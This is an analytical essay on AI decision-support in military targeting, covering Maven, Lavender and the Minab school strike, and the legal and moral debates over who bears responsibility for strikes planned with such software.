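The software has also done different jobs in different wars. In Somalia and Syria it marked vehicles and people in drone video. In Gaza it reportedly scored individuals on how likely they were to be militants, and in Iran it proposed sites from military records. A program can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. One that recognises trucks accurately, for example, may fail to detect that part of a naval base has become a school.

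### How Maven passes targets to people

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, puts data from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one screen. Its other main component is computer vision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how the Pentagon and its contractors trained algorithms on vast amounts of drone video and other imagery, then applied them to live feeds to detect objects. Google was the first big technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it.

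Maven marks an object in a picture or brings up a site from the records, and staff decide whether to nominate it as a target. Maven also helps them identify the most important targets and choose weapons, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Staff plan the strike by clicking and dragging in the same program, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains. A person then approves the strike, so Maven is a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

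By 2026 Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude, though accounts of its role differ. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. This difference matters little in practice if officers nominate nearly every point of interest, because the software has then in effect chosen the targets.

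Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited in Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. An experimental Air Force program tested in 2021 had about 25 percent accuracy but 90 percent confidence in its answers. These figures are old, and the current software is probably much better. They also measure only object recognition, and a strike can go wrong after a correct detection.

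### Somalia and Syria

One such strike may have happened in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

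If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat its occupants as a threat. Without the detection, they would probably have driven home. A better detector can therefore lead to more civilian deaths even if every detection is correct, because it gives people more chances to misjudge what they see.

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Its November 2026 study compares the two years before Maven reached the country, in December 2017, with the two years after. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

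| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

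The higher toll per strike is also uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in four. A few very deadly strikes could also considerably change the number of deaths per strike.

The study can't separate Maven's effect from other changes in the campaign. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement that strikes there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes, more deaths per strike, or both. Maven is meant to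 find more targets faster, so it may well have contributed, but the campaign would probably have grown under the looser rules even without it.

Comparing Somalia with another war would not solve the problem, because Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month. Comparing strikes inside and outside the area with looser rules might help, but there may be too few strikes to compare. A record of which strikes used AI would help researchers most, but the Pentagon rarely discloses that information.

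Official casualty figures would be a poor substitute for the Airwars count. In 2018 the US military's Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian harm in Somalia and judged two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The Intercept (2020) reported that the relaxed standards may also have led the command to count more civilians as combatants, so a drop in the official civilian death toll could have reflected a change in counting. Airwars avoids that problem by relying partly on local sources, but its count depends on how well people report each strike.

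Airwars found no sign in Somalia of the reduction in civilian harm that advocates of AI targeting claim, and this narrower conclusion of its study is sound. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but that is a claim about what the software can do, not evidence from the campaign.

A later strike in Iraq shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI was involved. On 2 February 2024, a US strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student. According to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an American official said around that time that the military was using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". But when Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". Both statements could be true, since the software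 may have helped with some strikes and not this one. But the lack of any indication is evidence that AI wasn't used only if the military would have recorded its use.

### Gaza

Reporters have described two Israeli programs used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender scores individuals on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An error can put the wrong person on a list and lead to an attack on that person's home.

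The best-known account of Lavender comes from the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, which published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in April 2024. They said the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

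If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. Checking that each target was a man would catch only the women among them. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Investigating each name properly would have taken far longer.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers described 20-second checks that replaced this examination, while the military described an examination that came before any such check. Only records of individual decisions could show how often each occurred.

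Later accounts dispute some of the conclusions critics drew from the early reports. Manson, interviewed for GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), said that American officials who had analysed the Israeli approach thought Israel had stayed within the laws of war, although it was "leaning in towards autonomous processes" more than the United States. These officials belong to a close ally's military, so their legal judgement is not independent. Their remark about autonomy is stronger evidence because it partly supports the critics.

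Carnegie Endowment (2026) challenges critics' assumption, often made without evidence from targeting, that officers defer to such software. It describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The result is a reason not to treat automation bias as proven, but an officer with a long list of names and a commander waiting may behave differently. Someone who is generally reluctant to trust a machine can also still miss its mistakes.

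An internal audit found that some of the military's AI systems for Arabic misunderstood key slang words and phrases, according to NZ Herald. Such an error could make a harmless message look like evidence against its sender, and a reviewer who saw only the translation would have no reason to object.

The volume of strikes is better documented. The Israeli military said its "target factory" had completed more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war, or about 440 a day. Just Security reports that Israel attacked about 25,000 targets in a little over two months, more than four times the number in earlier Gaza wars. Israel had run out of known targets in those wars, and AI made such shortages less of a constraint.

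Israel also changed how much civilian harm it would accept. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told NZ Herald that the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant in 2014, and about 15 for a low-level one in the Gaza war. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but commanders set the limit. If the software correctly estimated that 14 civilians were inside, commanders would have rejected the strike under the old limit but could have approved it under the new one.

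Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that decision-support systems contributed to a devastating civilian toll. It cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 percent of the people killed by May 2025 were civilians. That figure treats everyone the military had not identified by name as a fighter as a civilian, so it may be somewhat too high. It also covers everyone killed, whether by artillery, ground troops, or strikes that AI helped plan. The paper attributes civilian harm to tactics and casualty limits as well as to weapons. As in Somalia, the software could plausibly have increased the harm, but nobody can yet say by how much.

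### The pace in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86.4 seconds. If *n* teams review targets in parallel, each team has *n* × 86.4 seconds per target. Critics sometimes treat 86.4 seconds as the time available to consider each target, which would be correct only if a single team reviewed them all one after another.

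| Teams reviewing at once | Average time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 200 | 4 hours 48 minutes |

Several groups usually handle each target in turn, and the smallest group limits the pace. If 50 teams of analysts send their files to five legal advisers, each adviser has about seven minutes per target. A single commander who must approve every target has 86 seconds for each, regardless of the number of analysts.

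Planners could also have reviewed the fixed targets before the war, so the strike rate doesn't show that reviews were short. To find out how long reviews took, an investigator would need to know how many reviewers worked at each step and when each one opened and approved a file.

The pace slowed after the first day. The remaining 12,000 targets average about 410 a day, or one every three and a half minutes, which is similar to the rate Israel announced for the start of the Gaza war. The same staff would have had more than twice as long for each target, but more of the targets were probably new, so staff couldn't have done as much of the work in advance.

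Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that the windows for review were "exceedingly small". Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to Axios. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. This suggests that software can supply targets faster than a war plan can make good use of them. It is not a test of Maven itself, because an air campaign with the same aims might have failed with any software. (Whether the pace was necessary in the first place is a separate dispute.)

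### The school in Minab

Around 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the compound, but a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Air Force Times cited. The school also had its own website and was active on social media.

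A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Woodcock and Dorsey report that at least 95 others were wounded. Estimates of the dead have ranged from 156 to at least 175, and in July there was still no complete list of names. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but liability for the strike is a separate question from what caused it.

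The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that initial investigations found that a precision strike hit the school directly, rather than the school being caught in the blast from an attack on the base. The missiles apparently went where planners had sent them, so the mistake was in choosing the target.

The US government has not officially accepted responsibility. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. But in late June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us," and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

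The Pentagon has not published its full inquiry. Cooper ordered it in March as a "15-6", an administrative investigation that can lead to disciplinary action, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The officer in charge came from outside Central Command and submitted a first version in April, but lawmakers told CNN that Central Command had held it since then, as KEYT reported in July. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

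### What went wrong before the strike

The most detailed account is Bloomberg's September investigation, which cites people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, that Maven then recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

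The outdated record is the most basic cause, because a correct one would almost certainly have kept the school off the list. The Decoder reports that an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the note was missed and that military systems were not connected. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also given Iran's navy low priority while it concentrated on missiles and on other countries. Such failures can also happen without AI, as in 1999, when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because military databases still listed it at its old address.

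Officials apparently had warnings that such records were out of date. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If both accounts are accurate, staff trusted the software's target recommendations but ignored its alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Automation bias alone does not explain that combination, but time pressure may, since people in a hurry have reason to accept whichever output lets them continue.

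Staff cuts removed another chance to find the mistake. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Pentagon had set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but ProPublica reported that its mission was dissolved as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. A specialist who spent an hour on the site might well have found the school's website or noticed the wall and the separate entrance. Twenty specialists working eight-hour days could have given an hour to each of 1,000 sites in just over six days. Without knowing the old team's size, however, it is hard to say whether it would have reached this site.

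Software is the most disputed cause of the strike. Semafor's headline blames humans, not AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts the blame on AI in its headline, but the article also lists old intelligence and staff cuts. Lawfare argues that the real problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not it includes AI. These accounts mostly agree on what happened but differ on what to call the cause.

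Maven seems to have passed on a false label that people had put in the records. Nobody has reported that an image-recognition program mistook children for sailors. The system's accuracy at recognising objects therefore hardly matters here, and its speed may matter more. Bloomberg found that it cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. A slower staff would have had the same wrong record, but it might have left the school off the first day's list or noticed the error while checking the file. This is only a plausible guess, since slow staffs also make such mistakes.

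Human approval was the last chance to stop the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though this was his assessment and not a finding. Even a careful approver could have missed the error because, as Semafor notes, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. If 10 of 1,000 target files were out of date, approvers who read only the files would catch none of the 10, however long they took. If they also checked recent pictures and that caught 80 percent of such errors, two outdated files would remain undetected.

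The blame cannot be divided neatly among the causes, because the effect of skipping one check depends on whether the other took place. Suppose re-verification and a civilian-harm review would each have had an independent 70 percent chance of finding the school. The chance of missing it would have been 9 percent with both checks, 30 percent with only one, and 100 percent with neither. Skipping one check would therefore have raised the chance of missing the school by 21 percentage points if the other took place, and by 70 points if it did not.

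Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). But the target-development platform reportedly already warned about old intelligence, so another alert will help only if officers need a good reason to skip it.

### The missing comparison

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the software. An army without Maven might have struck fewer targets, taken longer, used the same outdated records, or sent ground troops instead. Some of those choices would have killed fewer civilians and others more.

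Advocates and critics disagree partly because they measure different things. Civilian deaths per strike can fall while total civilian deaths rise. Suppose software cut deaths per strike by 40 percent but also led an army to carry out 2.4 times as many strikes, about the increase in Somalia. Total deaths would rise by 44 percent (0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44).

More strikes early in a war could instead shorten it and save lives later, although there is little evidence of this in the Iran war so far. Without a comparison, neither a long list of deadly AI-assisted strikes nor a low death toll in another campaign can show whether AI made targeting better or worse.

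The cases are still useful evidence against broad claims. If a person approved the attack on the school in Minab, then having a human in the loop does not reliably prevent such mistakes. Barisha suggests that finding more objects does not necessarily protect more people. The Somalia figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that introducing AI is enough to reduce civilian deaths, whatever else an army changes.

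An army could fill part of the gap without waiting for another war. It could take old target files whose true status is now known and give them to two groups of officers, one with Maven and one without. If each group received 100 outdated files among many correct ones, and one group caught 70 while the other caught 50, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The officers would have to work under realistic time limits, without being told how many files are outdated.

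Such a test would measure how well people review targets, but not whether faster software leads commanders to attack more of them. Finding that out would require records from real campaigns showing whether AI proposed each target, how old the intelligence was, how long each person spent on it and what the strike hit. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". He also says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers rarely build them.

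## Who is responsible for a decision made with a machine?

Someone asking who was responsible for a mistaken strike may want to know what caused it, who deserves blame, or whose job it is to answer for it. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* calls these causal, moral and role responsibility. A program can be causally responsible for a death, as a storm can. A commander may have to answer for a strike without deserving blame.

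An invented strike helps to separate them. On the first night of a war, a targeting program recommended a building that a military database listed as an ammunition store. The building had become a clinic three years earlier, and the strike killed eleven people. Four parties contributed to the mistake:

- The *records office* had received a note about the clinic eighteen months before and left it in a queue.
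- The *supplier's* engineers had moved the date of each record to a second screen, because users complained of clutter. The manual did mention that the program's confidence score ignored the age of records.
- The *commander*, who approved the strike, had told staff to skip the usual re-check of old records so that the target list would be ready in time.
- The *analyst* had 60 files to review in an eight-hour shift, or eight minutes each. The analyst never opened the second screen and recommended the strike.

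### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to war, well before his work with Henschke on machine-led teams. Together their arguments run as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that its makers and users could neither predict nor control.
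3. It would therefore be unfair to blame them for some of the harm it does.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. So for some harms, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the company loses money. Normally, responsibility passes from the manufacturer to the user because the manual describes how the machine will behave. A manual can't do this for a lift that has changed its own behaviour since leaving the factory.

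Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, and the aircraft has learned from experience since they built it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander might be held responsible for accepting a risk, as an artillery officer is when a shell may land off target, but Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. The machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that matters morally. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for an adult to control them but are too young to bear the blame.

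The two papers draw different conclusions. Matthias thinks societies can't do without learning machines, so morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for each death, so it would be wrong to use such weapons. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to a weapon that *typically* makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

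### When a person approves each strike

Both papers are mainly about machines that act alone. The clinic strike would not have happened without the commander's approval, so the commander had at least formal control. But the commander did not know the facts.

Matthias considers human checking only briefly, for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, and calls it the "trivial solution". The program is meant for places with no expert to check it, and if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. This argument is less convincing for armies, which have experts but too few. Matthias later makes a better point, that people cannot really supervise a machine that has more information than they do.

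Sparrow raises the same difficulty about a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong.

Not knowing something excuses a person only if they had no reasonable way to learn it. A pilot with four seconds to act can't check an icon, but the analyst could have opened the second screen in a moment. If eight minutes per file was too little to do the job properly, more of the responsibility lies with whoever set that pace. A true gap in responsibility remains only if everyone took reasonable care, and a strike like that is close to an ordinary accident. Human approval therefore makes the gap much narrower than it is for a machine acting alone, provided investigators look beyond the person who approved the strike.

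### The moral crumple zone

People assigning blame for a decision made with a machine may look no further than its operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary from EPIC, a network for ethnographers, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

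Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites research on aviation which found that people continued to hold the pilot responsible as automation took over more of the flying. Bo, an international lawyer, worries that courts will treat the operators of targeting systems the same way.

The analyst is the obvious person to hold responsible for the clinic strike, because the analyst's name is on the recommendation and the software's log shows that the second screen was never opened. But the mistake may be what Bo, borrowing from the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, calls a *forced error*, one that earlier conditions made inevitable. An inquiry could test this by giving the same file to 50 other analysts under the same conditions. If 45 of them also missed the date, replacing the analyst would achieve little.

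The military record fits Elish's idea only partly. American inquiries largely cleared the USS Vincennes crew and the Patriot battery crew that shot down a British Tornado. This spared the nearest operators, but it may also have protected the people who wrote the procedures and designed the training.

The responsibility gap is a shortage of blame and the moral crumple zone is blame put on the wrong person, so fixing one can cause the other. The quickest way to close a gap is to decide in advance that whoever approves a strike is responsible for it, but that person may then be blamed wrongly. Excusing operators who relied on bad information avoids this but may leave nobody to be held responsible for the deaths. Both problems can follow the same strike, if the analyst loses their career and nobody asks about the re-check. Sparrow described the dilemma in 2007, writing that using autonomous weapons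 would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

### Precautions, crimes and commanders

Under Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

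The clinic could not move, so the commander would struggle to argue that a ten-minute re-check was not feasible. Software can make this duty more demanding. If a program can compare a file with last week's satellite picture in a minute, an army has little excuse for skipping a check that once took a day.

But failing to take precautions is not automatically a crime. Heller explains in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, sometimes also covers recklessness, which means seeing a risk and going ahead anyway. A soldier who fires at a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. By that standard, the analyst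 is not a war criminal. The commander might be, but only if he or she recognised the danger in skipping the re-check and the court accepted recklessness as enough.

Commanders can also be liable for crimes their forces commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible if they had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known that those forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps. Civilian superiors, such as a supplier's executives, can be liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Prosecutors don't need to name the guilty subordinates. In the case of Naser Orić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it is enough to show that they belonged to a unit or group under the commander's control.

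But the commander is liable only if there was a crime to prevent or punish. If the analyst made an honest mistake, there was no crime. The "should have known" test can therefore apply to a commander who ignores signs that soldiers are murdering prisoners, but not to one who ignores signs that a database is out of date.

Heller argues that having many people involved can make prosecution easier, because only one of them needs to have guilty knowledge. His example is an autonomous weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones. The officer who switched it on may not have known this could happen, but a court could still convict a programmer who knew about the fault.

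Responsibility for the clinic strike is harder to assign. The records office knew that the building had changed, the engineers knew that dates were difficult to see, and the commander knew that nobody was re-checking. Together they knew enough to foresee the disaster, but none of them could have foreseen it alone, and criminal law does not usually combine what several people knew into one guilty mind. Staffs can fail in this way without software, but AI makes it more likely by bringing in engineers, data labellers and others who never see the target.

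Bo expects the law to adapt. If people's main job becomes supervising machines, more cases will concern failures to supervise and risks that people should have foreseen. When Bo wrote, no court had heard a war crimes case about an AI-enabled targeting system. National military law already covers some carelessness that war crimes law does not. American service members, for example, can face punishment for neglecting their duties even if they meant no harm.

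Since the Hague Convention of 1907, treaties have also made a state responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation if it breaks the rules. Nobody has to prove that a particular officer had a guilty mind, so the families from the clinic could have a sound claim against the state even if every individual defendant would be acquitted. They would have difficulty finding a court that could hear it, though. Compensation also wouldn't tell them who was responsible and why their relatives died, which Sparrow thinks they are also owed.

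### Shared responsibility

One reply to the gap argument is that armies already have ways to assign responsibility for actions that no single person fully controls. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, distinguishes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what a commander does (make decisions and lead). On this view, commanders answer for the systems they choose to field, including faults they did not know about.

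Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility for a machine's acts beforehand, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. A general who will have to answer for the clinic then has a strong reason to ask how old the records are. The arrangement also meets part of Sparrow's objection, since the officer agreed to the risk. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty. A general who did everything right can still be expected to explain, apologise and perhaps resign, which is role responsibility. Punishing that general as a criminal would make the general another crumple zone, taking the blame without being at fault.

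Blame is not divided among people the way a debt can be, so sharing responsibility need not leave each person with less. The clinic would probably still be standing if the records office had filed the note, the engineers had left the date on the first screen, the commander had kept the re-check, or the analyst had looked. Each of them could have prevented all eleven deaths, so it would be odd to hold each responsible for only a quarter of the deaths. Some can still be more to blame than others, because they had more time, more authority or a clearer warning.

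| Account | Analyst | Commander | Supplier | Records office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Did not know the record was old | Did not know about the clinic | Did not control the strike | Did not control the strike |
| Moral crumple zone | Takes most of the blame | Largely escapes it | Escapes it | Escapes it |
| War crimes law | No crime if the mistake was honest | Possible crime if reckless | No crime without knowledge of the likely harm | No crime without knowledge of the likely harm |
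| Responsibility accepted in advance | Answers to the commander | Answers for the whole strike | Answers to its customer | Answers to its own superiors |
| State responsibility | State answers | State answers | State answers for relying on the product | State answers |
| Shared responsibility | For not looking at the date | For cancelling the re-check | For hiding the date | For ignoring the note |

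Shared responsibility, the last row, is the fairest answer but also the easiest to abuse. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who write that after a strike "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". The targeting staff blame pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the intelligence. Shared responsibility works only if an inquiry establishes what each party should have done and attaches a consequence to each failure.

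### Accountability for Minab

The public knows a good deal about what may have caused the strike on the school in Minab but almost nothing about whom the military holds responsible. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the inquiry found anyone at fault or, if so, how senior they were.

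The UN mission's standard, reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, is lower than what a criminal conviction requires. A court would need proof of what a particular person knew, which the reported alerts about old intelligence could provide. It would suggest recklessness if a senior officer read the alerts and told staff to carry on, but would look more like negligence if tired staff clicked through them. In either case, it would be hard to argue that checking the school was not feasible, because it was a fixed site that planners could have checked before the war.

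People can also blame software for human failures. The outdated intelligence and staff cuts that reportedly contributed to the strike came from people's oversights and decisions, not from the AI in Erfan's headline. Blaming the program ends nobody's career, and it could protect senior leaders as effectively as blaming an analyst would.

### Whether human judgement matters in itself

Heller's broader reply to worries about accountability is that many harms are already nobody's fault, because human soldiers also make honest mistakes. He thinks the lack of anyone to blame is a reason to worry about autonomous weapons only if they produce such harms more often than soldiers do.

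Suppose an army without software makes 100 mistaken strikes, 80 of them honest mistakes for which no court could convict anyone. With software it makes 40, of which 36 are honest. The share with nobody to convict has risen from 80 to 90 percent, but the number has fallen from 80 to 36, so the software is better by Heller's test. Sparrow could still object to the higher share, because his objection concerns what is typical of a weapon. If the software also led the army to carry out 2.4 times as many strikes, about the increase in Somalia, the 36 would become 86 and the software would be worse by Heller's test.

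Bo rejects the comparison because there are no good statistics on how often people make targeting errors, and so no reliable baseline. Bo also thinks lawyers should try to shrink the existing gap before accepting it as the standard for machines.

The deeper disagreement is about whether human judgement has moral worth apart from its results. In the 2023 article, Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. Heller also doubts that mercy always helps. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

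Heller also argues that a weapon doesn't decide anything, because it carries out rules that people gave it. On this view, the people who chose the kinds of target made the decision to kill. This is reasonable for a weapon with an explicit list of targets, but less convincing for a trained neural network because, as Matthias points out, nobody can read the rules it follows.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics do not need to believe that soldiers are good. They argue that killing has a moral meaning that only a human can understand, and that the law of war was written by and for flawed people. Even a soldier who fires into an area without knowing exactly who is there understands what it means to take a life, and a comparison of error rates leaves out that understanding.

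In his 2025 answer, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller asks why that understanding should matter more than reducing civilian deaths. He says he would join the campaign against killer robots if machines proved worse than soldiers at following the law, and complains that his critics don't name any evidence that would change their minds. He also puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and accepts that machines may be unable to handle close fighting in cities for decades, if ever. In human-machine teams, he would keep people in the loop only when the machine can't be trusted.

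Heller is right that refusing a safer weapon would lead to more deaths, and Schwarz and Renic do not say how many would be too many. But they do show that a lower error rate can't replace a person who understood what they were doing and can be asked about it. An army might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy to keep such a person involved, but a large loss would be much harder to justify to the people who would die as a result.

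The dispute matters less when a person only clicks "accept". Schwarz and Renic cite a system that lets people authorise up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. At that pace, a person adds little accuracy, so Heller would have no reason to keep a person involved. The person also hardly has time for the judgement that Schwarz and Renic value.

### What investigators would need

Heller expects autonomous systems to make some investigations easier, because they leave a digital trail. If an officer deliberately ordered an unlawful attack, there would probably be a trace of it in the machine. Most of the hard cases involve carelessness, and for those investigators would need to know what each person saw, could have seen and had time to do. For the clinic, the useful records would include:

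- the exact screens the analyst and commander saw, and any alert they dismissed
- the history of the database entry, including the unread note
- the version of the software, its settings, and the faults its supplier already knew about
- the order to skip the re-check, who gave it, and who objected
- the number of staff on the shift and the files assigned to each

Ordinary software logs cover the first item well and the fourth hardly at all. They record every click the analyst made but not the meeting where someone decided that old records could wait. An inquiry that relies on them will see the analyst's failure in much more detail than the commander's, and is likely to create a moral crumple zone unintentionally. Orders to drop a check should therefore go into the same log, with the reason and the name of the person who gave the order. Someone outside both the unit and the supplier should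 keep a copy, because either might benefit from losing it.

Even complete logs would not show why a neural network ranked the clinic so highly. Bo warns that opaque software may make it impossible to prove what caused what. Investigators could partly solve this by saving the software exactly as it was on the night and running it again with one thing changed. If the clinic drops off the list once its database entry is correct, the old entry was a cause of the recommendation, even if nobody can explain how the program produced it. They could then give both versions of the file to analysts who have not heard of the case, with the date on the first screen for half of them, and count how many still recommend the strike.
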